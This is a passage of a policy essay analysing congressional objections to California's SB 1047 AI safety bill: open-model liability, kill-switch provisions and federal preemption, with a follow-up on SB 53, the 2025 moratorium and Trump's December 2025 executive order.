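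The claim that the bill neglected other AI problems was weaker. Wiener explained that Congress often combines proposals on a subject into one large bill, while California usually considers them separately, so nobody in Sacramento expected SB 1047 to deal with every problem. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects including sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material, discrimination by automated decision tools and the labelling of AI-generated content. The session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still under consideration. He added that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 were also opposing these other bills.

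None of the nine bills dealt with job losses or environmental damage, which Lofgren had also named. But the list shows that legislators were working on deepfakes, misinformation and discrimination at the same time as on catastrophic risks. Gandhi agreed with the members that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes and called for a "both/and" approach. Newsom went on to sign 17 other AI bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call, though he echoed the members' complaint in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) by praising bills on "current, rapidly evolving risks". The claim of neglect requires evidence that SB 1047 used up time or political support that one of these other bills needed, and the letters to Wiener and Rivas offer none.

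### Controlling DNA instead of models

Lofgren and Eshoo proposed an alternative for the gravest risks, suggesting federal rules on the "physical tools" needed to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to stop people from using AI to build them. A model can supply instructions, but an attacker still needs materials and equipment, which regulators understand much better than language models. Kapoor and colleagues had made a similar suggestion in the footnote on biological attacks, which said that information might not be the main barrier and that "stronger interventions might lie downstream".

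The most developed example is DNA synthesis. Laboratories can order custom strands of DNA online, and scientists have known for more than two decades how to rebuild some viruses from such strands. Under a screening rule, the manufacturer checks each order for dangerous sequences and verifies that the customer is legitimate before shipping. This avoids the hardest problem in SB 1047, because the manufacturer examines a specific sequence and buyer and does not have to predict everything a general-purpose model might do.

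In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory for sellers of DNA and makers of the machines that produce it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Executives of DNA companies also signed, so some signatories were asking for regulation of their own industry. The signatories also wanted companies to keep records of orders, which would help investigators to trace an attack assembled from sequences that looked harmless individually. They included Sayash Kapoor, whose paper Lofgren had cited against SB 1047, and Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whom Wiener had quoted in the bill's defence.

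So the members were right that controls on physical tools could attract support from people who disagree about AI. The signatories say that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". But their letter also undercuts the assurance Lofgren and Eshoo gave Rivas that "robust controls" already existed for many of the physical threats. Controls on synthetic DNA were largely voluntary. The main companies had agreed on safeguards in 2009, and many of the largest screened their orders, but nearly two years after the letter to Rivas the signatories were still asking Congress to require the rest to do so.

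By then legislators had introduced several proposals for mandatory screening, but none had advanced, according to Quartz. The signatories urged Congress to act before the end of its session and said that states should consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. The objections resemble those made against SB 1047. Critics argue that judgments about which sequences are dangerous are subjective and that compliance costs could burden smaller companies. Regulating laboratories instead of models narrows the scientific question, but people still disagree about which sequences should count as dangerous.

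Screening also addresses only some of the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. It would make some biological attacks harder, and controls on chemicals and nuclear material do the same for other weapons. No comparable physical control exists for a cyberattack on a power grid, which needs little more than computers and a network connection, or for an AI system that causes damage while acting largely on its own. Both kinds of harm are among the bill's main categories of critical harm, and physical controls alone would not have addressed them. Such controls are still a good complement to rules on developers, and nothing in SB 1047 would have stopped Congress from adopting them.

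### How the objection looks in 2026

Evidence on dangerous capabilities since 2024 has strengthened Wiener's case. The June 2026 letter states that AI systems "now outperform PhD-level virologists" on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties. The signatories, who include the heads of the companies that build the most capable models, see "a real possibility" that lack of knowledge will become less of a barrier to would-be attackers. The risk is much harder to call hypothetical now that the people building these systems describe it this way and ask Congress to prepare for it.

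They are less certain about what these capabilities mean in practice. The letter calls the evidence on present-day biological threats "genuinely mixed". A test showing that a model knows more virology than a virologist does not establish whether an amateur with that model could carry out the work, which also requires skill, equipment and materials. This part of Lofgren's argument has held up best. Evaluators have become better at measuring what models know, but it is still hard to turn a test score into a probability of mass casualties, which is closer to what a court would need to decide whether a risk was unreasonable.

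Standards have developed too, though unevenly. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had made it "an industry best practice" to create, use and publish safety frameworks, but that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. So within about a year of the veto there was a recognisable common practice that a law could refer to, and it had developed without SB 1047. That gives some support to Lofgren's preference for waiting, but the legislators concluded that voluntary practice still fell short and made reporting compulsory.

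Auditing was further behind. SB 1047 would have required independent audits from January 2026. In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described AI auditing as a "nascent industry", and the version of the bill it analyzed delayed audits until 2030 to give auditors time to catch up. The committee had backed SB 1047 a year earlier, so this looks like a concession that SB 1047's audit deadline was too early.

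SB 53 also handles unfinished science differently. It requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law. A company can do that honestly even when the standards are incomplete, because it has to report its practices, not prove that its tests are adequate. The readiness objection therefore has much less force against this requirement.

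## The objection that the bill would harm open models and California's economy

Lofgren's economic objection depended only partly on the state of AI testing. She told Wiener that SB 1047 would hold a model's original developer liable when someone else misused it, and that "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models". Small companies would then lose access to models they could not afford to build. She also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. In the letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo added that the bill could entrench the largest AI companies.

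Industry opponents were making similar arguments. A few days before Lofgren wrote, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that his bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in technology. Gandhi said it was inaccurate to claim that the bill would slow open-source innovation.

The predictions about small companies depend on the first prediction, that liability would end open releases. Companies could leave California even if open releases continued.

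### Liability for other people's versions

SB 1047's duty of care covered derivatives of a model as well as the developer's own copies. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off customers, but it can do neither for copies that others run after it publishes the model's parameters. The developer of an open model would therefore have had to take nearly all of its precautions before release.

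In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across the whole range of fine-tuning for which the bill made it responsible, writing that it was "not clear that this is possible". The original developer was responsible for versions that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that made a model "covered". Far less than that can change how a model behaves. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's guidance suggested that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, could start to alter a model's behaviour. On those figures, the original training used 65 million times as much text.

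Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) defends the bill against several misreadings but accepts part of this objection. It reports that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that a company that released a dangerous model without restriction had not taken reasonable care.

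Lofgren was right that liability would have discouraged some open releases. It would mainly have discouraged the release of models with dangerous capabilities, because a safeguard that anyone can remove for $2.50 offers little defence. A model would have carried little legal risk if it could not help with a weapon or a major cyberattack even without its safeguards. The hard cases are models whose developers cannot tell how dangerous they are. A cautious company might keep such a model closed, and if the model was in fact harmless, the public would lose something useful.

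Lofgren accepted that the risks of openly releasing dangerous models might justify the precaution, but said that "current evidence suggests otherwise". She cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. By her account, the NTIA had asked for public comment and concluded that the government should not restrict access to open-weight models "at this time", but should monitor them for risks.

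This was respectable support, since the NTIA had examined the same question only weeks earlier. But the NTIA's advice was about the present, and the bill was written for larger models. The bill also applied the same duties to open and closed models, although open developers would have found them harder to meet.

Brookings adds that negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, so the bill matters for open models only where it went further. It would have done so by letting the attorney general sue over a release that broke the safety rules, and by voiding any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to users. Open-source licences commonly disclaim responsibility for what users do, but a developer could not have relied on such a disclaimer against the state.

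### One open model and two modified versions

Suppose a company called Alder trains a model with 2×10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million and lets anyone download it. Birch, a start-up, fine-tunes a copy with 2×10^24 operations for $2 million. Cedar, a larger company, fine-tunes another with 4×10^25 operations for $40 million. Criminals then use Birch's version in one attack on the power grid and Cedar's in another. Each attack causes $600 million in damage, enough to count as a critical harm.

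| | Before the August amendments | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's duty | Give reasonable assurance that its model and derivatives pose no unreasonable risk | Take reasonable care to avoid such a risk |
| Birch's duty | None | None |
| Cedar's duty | The same as Alder's, for its own new covered model | The same as Alder's, for its own new covered model |
| Whom the state could sue over Birch's version | Alder, if it broke its duties | Alder, if it broke its duties and its model materially enabled the harm |
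| Whom the state could sue over Cedar's version | Mainly Cedar | Mainly Cedar |
| Who must be able to shut a model down | Alder and Cedar, for the copies they control; arguably Alder for downloaded copies of its original too | Alder and Cedar, only for the copies they control |

Birch would have had no duties under either text, though its victims could have sued it for ordinary negligence. The final definition, read literally, did not count such a cheap modification as a derivative. That gap would probably not have protected Alder, because its original model might have "materially enabled" the attack. Alder's protocol would also have had to address the possibility that others would modify the model dangerously.

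Cedar would have become a developer itself because it passed both the computing and the $10 million thresholds. A company that spent $20 million on 2×10^25 operations would have stayed below the computing threshold, and Alder would have remained responsible for that version. Even with Cedar as a developer, Alder would have kept some responsibility, because its protocol had to address whether people could use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

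Two earlier drafts were harder on Alder because they would have left it responsible for Cedar's version. Brookings notes that under the May draft, one company could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. The Assembly committee's June rewrite set the threshold for transferring liability at 25 percent of the computing used in the original training. For Alder's model that is 5×10^25 operations, more than Cedar used.

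In the final text, Alder's penalty for a first violation could have reached $20 million, or 10 percent of its computing cost. Cedar's could have reached $4 million, or $24 million if a court also counted the computing that Alder had paid for. Damages, which the bill did not cap, could have been larger. If Alder estimated a 1 percent chance of having to pay for the whole $600 million loss, its expected cost would be $6 million. That is small compared with the cost of training, but Alder gives the model away and so has no sales revenue from it to offset the risk.

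The August amendments helped Alder by changing the standard of care and requiring that its model "materially" enable the harm. Calvin explained that Alder would not be liable if the attacker could have built a dangerous model just as easily without Alder's. The $10 million threshold, which he listed among the changes for open source, did not help Alder because it protected companies that modify models rather than those that release them.

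It might even have made Alder responsible for more. If computing prices had fallen by 90 percent, Cedar's project would have cost $4 million. Cedar would still have been a developer under the July text, but under the final text only Alder would have had any duties. The same would have happened if ten start-ups had each added a little training to the same copy, because the amendments counted only the training a company did itself.

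### The "kill switch"

Lofgren wrote that developers would have to build in kill switches allowing them to turn off an AI system "at any time", and that this would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models". Wiener replied that the bill clearly applied this requirement only to models in the developer's possession.

The wording had changed several times. An early draft covered copies on computers in the "custody, control, or possession" of the original developer or a company operating a computing cluster. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes a further exception, added in early June, for models whose licences the owner had not granted "on a discretionary basis". The exception seems to have been meant for open models, which anyone can use on the same terms, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was hard to interpret.

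The Assembly committee then simplified the definition but left it ambiguous, because only derivatives had to be "controlled by a developer". If a university downloaded Alder's model and ran it unchanged, that copy was a derivative outside Alder's control, but it could also be read as "a covered model", which the definition included whether or not Alder controlled it. Lofgren and Wiener argued about this version.

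Even the July text did not require Alder to be able to shut down Birch's version, because it was a modified copy outside Alder's control. Lofgren was therefore wrong about most of the products that people build by adapting an open model. She had a fair point about how the bill's wording applied to unmodified copies. Wiener was right about what the bill was meant to do, but he went too far in claiming that it was clear. The California Legislature settled the matter in August by adding "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model".

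The missing words mattered because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), in THE Journal, quotes a critic who made this point and complained that the bill did not explain how an open developer could comply. Under the broad reading of the July text, Alder could have complied only by keeping its model closed, but the final text would have let it release the model while keeping the ability to shut down copies on its own servers.

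Lofgren also argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system if the developer "could pull the plug". But a business that uses a model on the developer's servers already takes that risk, since the developer can withdraw the service. A business can avoid the risk by running an open model itself, which the final bill would still have allowed. For hosted models, the bill would also have required developers to consider any disruption to critical infrastructure when ordering a shutdown.

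Outsiders would still have had some power to stop a model. Under the July text, the state could ask a court to order the shutdown or deletion of models that developers controlled, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2024). The August amendments removed the explicit mention of those remedies, but a court could still grant any relief it thought appropriate. The bill would also have required cluster operators to be able to cut off their largest customers, which would have affected Cedar if it rented its computing, but not Birch.

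### What the amendments left unsolved

In their letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo concluded, partly on the advice of the Science Committee staff, that the bill "even as amended, would be adverse to the national interest". They attached the staff's memo on the amendments. Lofgren listed her remaining concerns in a statement quoted in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a post by an opponent of the bill. She cited the lack of evidence and the role of the federal government, and objected that the bill still applied "liability to downstream use" and relied on "arbitrary thresholds not backed in science".

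The Birch example supports her on liability, because Alder would still have been responsible for a version it had not made and could not withdraw. Industry opponents overstated this liability. In a coalition letter of 23 August, published by the technology trade group CCIA (2024), they objected that the bill held developers liable for "any potential harm" from models built on theirs. But under the bill's text at that point, the state would have had to show that Alder had broken its duties, and a court judging its care would have considered the quality of its protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers.

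Further amendments probably could not have met this objection without creating another problem. If Alder had no responsibility for Birch's version, no company would have had a duty under the bill to prevent the attack. Making Birch responsible would have put the burden on the small companies that Lofgren wanted to protect. The remaining option was to rely on punishing the attackers, which does little good if they are abroad or cannot pay for the damage.

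She was also right that the thresholds did not mark a known point at which models become dangerous. The Assembly committee conceded that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and that models ten times larger might prove harmless. The bill's figure of 10^26 matched a reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, while the European Union had chosen 10^25. The higher figure was more generous to open developers, though, and the state could have revised it as evidence improved.

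### Small companies, universities and the largest developers

Small companies and universities depend on models that richer companies give away, but they would not have lost any of the open models of 2024, since none was large enough to be covered. The Assembly committee put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing used for any existing model. Open models could therefore have grown about tenfold before the duties applied, and further as computing became cheaper, although the critic in THE Journal feared that the bill would freeze open development in 2024.

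The loss would have come later, if the best models passed the threshold and their developers kept them closed. Start-ups would then have had to pay for access or use weaker models. Researchers would have lost the chance to download those models and examine them in ways that a published safety protocol does not allow. Lofgren and Eshoo called openness "critical to the transparency and safety of these systems".

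A large company that charges for a closed model would have gained if the bill had removed free competitors, but one that releases open models would have faced the liability itself. Government Technology reported that the members' arguments seemed to echo the concerns of large technology companies that make open models. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that nearly every major AI developer and investor had raised concerns about the bill. That does not fit well with the idea that the bill favoured large companies as a group, though a company can dislike a rule that hurts it even if the rule hurts its rivals more.

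Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that the few regulated companies would influence the regulators "to protect their power". The bill had some protection against this. A nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community and one for the AI industry, had to approve changes to the computing thresholds. Its members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The regulators also could not have lowered the cost thresholds, so large companies could not have persuaded them to extend the bill to a start-up with a $5 million project.

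The companies most exposed to unfair competition were newcomers just above the bill's threshold. A firm training its first $110 million model would have needed an auditor, a safety protocol and senior compliance staff, as would a company with many times its revenue. Lofgren and Eshoo asked legislators to find ways for small firms to comply safely with the same requirements. That might have helped such a newcomer, but the bill imposed no requirements on most start-ups.

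### Whether companies would have left

Some legislators who let the bill advance also worried about growth. Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly committee that released it on 15 August, told the Los Angeles Times that many of them wanted rules that allowed guardrails "while not stifling innovation".

As evidence that companies might withhold models, Lofgren cited Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release in Europe its advanced multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text. She attributed the decision to Europe's "precautionary rules". It shows that a large developer may keep a product out of a major market because of regulation. But she did not identify the rules, and European law covers personal data as well as AI. If the dispute was over what data Meta could use for training, it would reveal little about the effect of liability for misuse. Withholding a product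 is also much less drastic than leaving, and she gave no example of a company that had moved.

Wiener replied that opponents had made similar predictions about other California laws, including the state's data privacy law, and that those predictions had "consistently proven false". The comparison is a reasonable answer to the general claim that regulation drives technology companies away. It is a weaker answer to the objection about open models, because a privacy law regulates how a company handles data rather than how strangers use its product.

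Wiener's better answer was that the duties depended on doing business in California, wherever the developer was based. If Alder moved its headquarters to Texas or incorporated in another state, it would still have had to comply as long as it kept selling to Californians. The bill's text is consistent with this, because it defines a developer by the training it performs and does not mention the company's location. By Wiener's account, even keeping one model out of California would not have been enough if the company did other business there.

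SB 1047's duties would still have applied to a company that left California, which removed the main legal reason to leave. But a founder who saw the bill as the first of many such laws might have opened the next laboratory elsewhere, in which case California would have lost the jobs and tax revenue.

Wiener's answer also has a limit, which Lofgren and Eshoo identified in the letter to Rivas. They pointed out that developers could release models in another state and Californians could download them. The state would have had little power over a developer with no business in California, particularly a foreign one. Lofgren and Eshoo used this to argue that the bill would not stop people from building weapons. But if Californians could still download capable models from elsewhere, local start-ups would have lost less than Lofgren feared. Developers who did business in the state and wanted to release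 their largest models openly would have had the most to lose.

### What SB 53 can reveal

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so researchers have had almost a year to look for the economic damage that opponents of SB 1047 predicted. No published study appears to have measured whether AI companies have moved, cut investment or withheld models because of the law. Total investment in California would not show the law's effect, because it depends far more on demand for AI and the cost of computing than on one state law. The number of new open models would not show it either, because companies also keep models closed to make money from them.

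Better data would still give only a weak test, because SB 53 lacks the rules that Lofgren thought would cause harm. It does not make developers liable, as SB 1047 would have, for critical harms caused through modified versions of their models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2025 that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down.

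If companies had left California because of SB 53, that would have been strong evidence for Lofgren, because SB 53 is milder than the bill she opposed. If they stay, that counts against the broad claim that any AI safety law would drive the industry out of the state, but it is little evidence of how they would have responded to SB 1047. It would be much more direct evidence if a developer withheld an open model because a law made it liable for other people's versions.

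## The objection that Congress should regulate, not California

The members also objected that California was the wrong government to write these rules. Near the end of their letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that the federal interest is sometimes so substantial that state legislatures "should defer to the federal legislative efforts", and that the subjects of SB 1047 were an example. They did not claim that federal law prevented California from acting. That would have been a much stronger objection, but it would have been wrong in August 2024.

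### Preemption and deference

When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption. It follows from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes valid federal law binding on the states whatever their own laws say. Courts recognise three kinds:

- express preemption, where Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something;
- field preemption, where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room, as with radiation safety at nuclear power plants;
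- conflict preemption, where a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Every form of preemption requires a federal law that displaces state law, and Congress had passed none on the safety of frontier models. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government, but a company could have complied with both that requirement and SB 1047.

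Even without a federal statute, courts can also strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses or burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits the state. Lofgren and Eshoo did not make this argument either. Its success would have been uncertain, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere.

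Courts will not enforce a state law that federal law preempts, but no rule otherwise requires a state legislature to defer to Congress. The objection therefore depends on whether Congress was likely to regulate AI better than California, and soon enough to be worth waiting for.

### The reasons for deferring

Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that because AI has an international reach, the federal government will have to negotiate rules with other countries and verify compliance. They were right that California could not do this, since the Constitution bars states from making treaties, but SB 1047 did not try to. Even without a treaty, a state can require a company to test its models, and American negotiators would not obviously be worse off if the largest developers already did what the negotiators wanted everyone else to do. If a later treaty or federal law conflicted with the state's rules, it would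 override them.

They argued that the United States led in AI but could lose its lead to China, so legislators had to take great care not to damage innovation. This argument against burdening developers applies equally to a federal law with the same burdens. It favours regulation by Congress only if Congress would write a better rule or combine its rule with powers that states lack, such as export controls.

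They also described federal work already under way. The AI law they had helped write in 2020 had led to NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and they had supported federal testbeds and a national computing resource for researchers. Congress, they wrote, was proceeding to "formulate a regulatory scheme for AI". But everything they listed as finished was research, funding or voluntary guidance. They were asking Rivas to give up a bill that was days away from a floor vote in favor of a federal scheme, but they did not describe that scheme, name a bill that would have put duties on frontier developers, or suggest when Congress might pass one.

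The letter only hints at a better argument for deferring to Congress. A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training would in practice have been a national rule. Voters in Ohio would have lived with its effects without electing anyone who wrote it. Congress could have overruled California at any time, but it struggles to pass technology laws and would also have struggled to pass one correcting a state's mistake. This gridlock gives states a reason to act, but it also makes their mistakes last longer unless the states fix them themselves.

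### Four California rules

The members had not usually wanted California to wait for Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged this, and wrote that they had "acted vigorously" to protect the state's privacy laws and its Clean Air Act exemptions from preemption, despite intense opposition in Congress and industry. Pelosi had also supported Wiener's 2018 net neutrality bill, SB 822. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike and not block or slow some of it.

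| | Federal position at the time | California's rule | What the members did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | The Clean Air Act bars states from setting standards for new cars, but lets California seek a waiver | In force for decades | Lofgren and Eshoo defended the exemption |
| Privacy, 2022 | No general privacy law; a bipartisan bill that would have displaced much of California's law had cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 | In force since 2020 | Eshoo and Barragán cast the two votes against the federal bill; Pelosi, then Speaker, withheld her support |
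| Net neutrality, 2018 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had repealed its own rules and declared that states could not replace them | SB 822 had passed the legislature and awaited the governor's signature | Pelosi appeared with Wiener to support it |
| AI safety, 2024 | No safety law for AI developers; Biden's executive order required some reporting | SB 1047 had passed the Senate and awaited an Assembly vote | Eight members asked for a veto; Pelosi issued a statement against the bill |

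The emissions case is the least like SB 1047. Congress regulated car exhaust itself and deliberately made an exception for California, which had started regulating it earlier. Other states can adopt California's standards but cannot write their own, so manufacturers face two sets of rules at most. The exemption that Lofgren and Eshoo defended was a compromise that Congress had written into the statute.

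The privacy dispute is much harder to reconcile with their position on AI. In 2022 a federal privacy bill with support from both parties cleared committee. Pelosi objected that it did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had under state law, and that states had to be able to respond to rapid changes in technology. The House never voted on the bill. Two years later she opposed a state AI bill, although no comparable federal bill was close to passing.

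Unlike SB 1047, SB 822 also faced a real legal threat. The FCC had claimed the power to preempt state rules, and the Justice Department sued California on the day the governor signed the bill. The department dropped the suit in 2021, and a federal appeals court let the law stand in 2022. Pelosi did not object to one state setting an example for a national network. She told the press conference that the legislation would "lead the way in the rest of the country", and said that the Trump administration had reversed the federal protections Eshoo had fought for.

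SB 1047 might be an exception because it was not yet law. Lofgren and Eshoo described the laws they had protected as "enacted", and a state has a better claim to keep a law that people already rely on than to pass a new one. This distinction fits the emissions and privacy laws but not SB 822, which was still unsigned when Pelosi backed it. SB 1047's national reach does not distinguish it from the others, because cars, personal data and internet traffic also cross state lines.

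Another possibility is that California should act when Washington is hostile and hold back when it is friendly. In 2018 the Trump administration had just abandoned net neutrality, while in August 2024 the Biden administration was working on AI safety. This is probably part of the explanation. But such a principle makes a state's safety law depend on who is president, and a presidential election was eleven weeks away when Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Rivas. It also doesn't explain why Pelosi sided with the state in 2022, when Biden was president and Democrats controlled both houses of Congress.

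National security is the most convincing difference between SB 1047 and regulation of emissions or net neutrality. The bill dealt with weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure, and only the federal government has the classified knowledge to test properly whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. This is a good reason for Congress to legislate and for federal agencies to help with testing, but a less clear reason for California to do nothing in the meantime. Preventing mass casualties is also an ordinary duty of state government, and nothing in the bill would have kept federal agencies from testing models.

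The remaining explanation is the quality of the bill. The members thought California's rules on emissions, privacy and net neutrality were good and SB 1047 was bad. This is a respectable reason to treat them differently, but it makes deference to Congress a consequence of their other objections, not a separate one. Their letter supports this reading, since Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the provisions that protected AI whistleblowers and made frontier developers publish safety information. If the subjects of SB 1047 belonged to Congress, California should not have been doing either of these things.

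### The reply that Congress had not acted

Wiener had answered the argument for leaving regulation to Congress a week before the letter to Rivas. Apart from the TikTok ban, he told Lofgren, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data", and it had no law on data privacy, net neutrality or the harms of social media. California had stepped in on all of these subjects, and he thought it had a duty to do the same on AI. He did not blame Lofgren, whose work he said he admired "in the face of massive institutional headwinds".

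Gandhi used the same list on behalf of Encode Justice, but was blunter. He found it surprising that members "mired in gridlock" on federal AI rules would obstruct a state that was making progress, and he called Congress's record on technology "woefully inadequate for decades". He argued that members who disliked state action could preempt it. Writing as an advocate for young people, he said they would inherit the consequences of delay and had already seen what happened when Congress did not regulate social media. He asked the members to retract their request for a veto if the Assembly passed the bill.

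Gandhi added that the members disagreed with their voters, citing a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047. Few voters could have known the bill well, so the result probably depended a lot on how the pollsters described it.

Wiener's line about floppy disks was an exaggeration. In 2018 Congress made websites liable for some sex trafficking, in 2020 it passed the AI research law that Lofgren and Eshoo cited, and in 2022 it approved tens of billions of dollars for semiconductors. But it had mostly funded technology or regulated narrow uses of it. Wiener and Gandhi were right about general duties for technology companies, the subject of SB 1047.

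Newsom did not fully accept the federal argument either, since his veto message allowed that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. The members' case for waiting rested on a prediction about Congress, and there are now more than two years of evidence on whether that prediction was right.

### From the veto to the moratorium

On 3 October 2024, days after the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the members asking them to act in Congress. The group reminded them that they had cited "ongoing work in Congress and in federal agencies" as the alternative to SB 1047, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024). MacKenzie reported that the group wanted to start with whistleblower protection, arguing that restrictive non-disclosure agreements had stopped employees of AI companies from telling federal officials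 about risks.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal whistleblower bill in May 2025. Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House version. Neither had signed the letter to Newsom. The bill does not appear to have become law.

The House task force on AI, which Pelosi had cited as evidence of federal progress, published its report in December 2024. Lieu and Obernolte led the task force, and Eshoo and Bera were among its 24 members. The report made 89 recommendations on subjects from energy to health care, and generally recommended small steps by existing agencies over one large law. It explained how Congress could preempt state laws and recommended studying the rules that already applied in each sector. The report was serious work, but it did not recommend anything like SB 1047's duties for frontier developers, and it was not the regulatory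 scheme that Lofgren and Eshoo had told Rivas was on its way.

A month later, on 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office. The order's reporting requirement for the largest models had been the part of the federal effort that bound companies. Congress had never put that requirement into law, so Trump could end it without congressional approval.

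In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill, although Congress had not yet written anything to replace the state laws. The committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24 along party lines, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025). Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) reported that the committee's chairman credited Obernolte, the Republican who had led the task force Pelosi praised, with an important part in drafting the moratorium.

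The committee vote was along party lines, with Peters and Barragán among the Democrats opposed. Eshoo and Cárdenas had retired from Congress in January. When the budget bill passed the full House by a single vote later that month, every Democrat opposed it, including Pelosi and the six signers still in Congress. The bill also cut taxes and health spending, so those votes are weak evidence of what any of them thought about AI.

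In a letter that Rep. Matsui's office (2025) published on 5 June, California Democrats in the House told Senate leaders that they had "strong objections" to the AI moratorium. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The members could oppose the moratorium without contradicting their request for a veto of SB 1047. They had asked one governor to reject one bill, while the moratorium would have barred every state from enforcing a wide range of AI laws for a decade. But both the veto and the moratorium would have left the public without a rule until Congress wrote one. Obernolte later argued for federal priority in terms close to the members' own. He called the moratorium "very misunderstood" and said the federal government needed to "go first", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026).

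In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered a second attempt at the moratorium, this time through the annual defence bill (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Another letter from Rep. Matsui's office (2025) opposed it, citing a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults, including 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security. Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill.

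### Trump's order of December 2025

After Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws, Trump tried to do much of it himself. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that on 11 December 2025 he signed an order against what the White House called a "patchwork" of state rules. California's new SB 53 was one of the laws it put at risk. *Federal Executive Order on State Artificial Intelligence Lawmaking* (Jungwirth and Ceja Cardenas, 2025) lists the order's main provisions: agencies were to challenge state laws that conflicted with the president's policy, some federal funding would depend on states not enforcing such laws, and the president's advisers were to draft a national framework for Congress.

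A president can direct the Justice Department to sue a state, but the department still needs a federal law or a constitutional rule that the state has broken. An agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it. The order asked the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state laws, but Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* argues that the FCC has no such authority, because Congress gave it power over communications providers, not AI companies. The order's instruction to draft a law for Congress also suggests that the White House knew the order could not fully preempt state laws on its own.

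On the day Trump signed the order, Lofgren called it "not lawful" in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025) and said a president who wanted to deal with contradictory state laws should work with both parties on a federal standard. Lieu called the order unconstitutional in *REP LIEU Statement on Trump's Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI* (2025), saying such an order "cannot create law and cannot preempt state authority". Wiener promised to fight the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*. The dispute continued into late November 2026, when the privacy group EPIC was arguing that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President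 or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In January, Lofgren (2026) told a House hearing that "in the absence of a Federal framework, we should be encouraging states to experiment" with ways to manage the risks to their citizens. Congress should not stop them, she said, "while we twiddle our thumbs". She said that some of California's laws were appropriate, and that the governor had vetoed other bills "with the support of the delegation" because they were not.

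She did not name SB 1047, though it is the obvious example. If she meant it, "the delegation" overstated the opposition, since only nine of California's 40 House Democrats had publicly opposed the bill. More importantly, there was no federal framework in August 2024 either, so by the standard she set out in January 2026, California should have been experimenting then too. She can consistently say that SB 1047 was not a good experiment, but that standard is much harder to reconcile with the advice to Rivas that states should defer on the whole subject while Congress worked on it.

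### The bills of 2026

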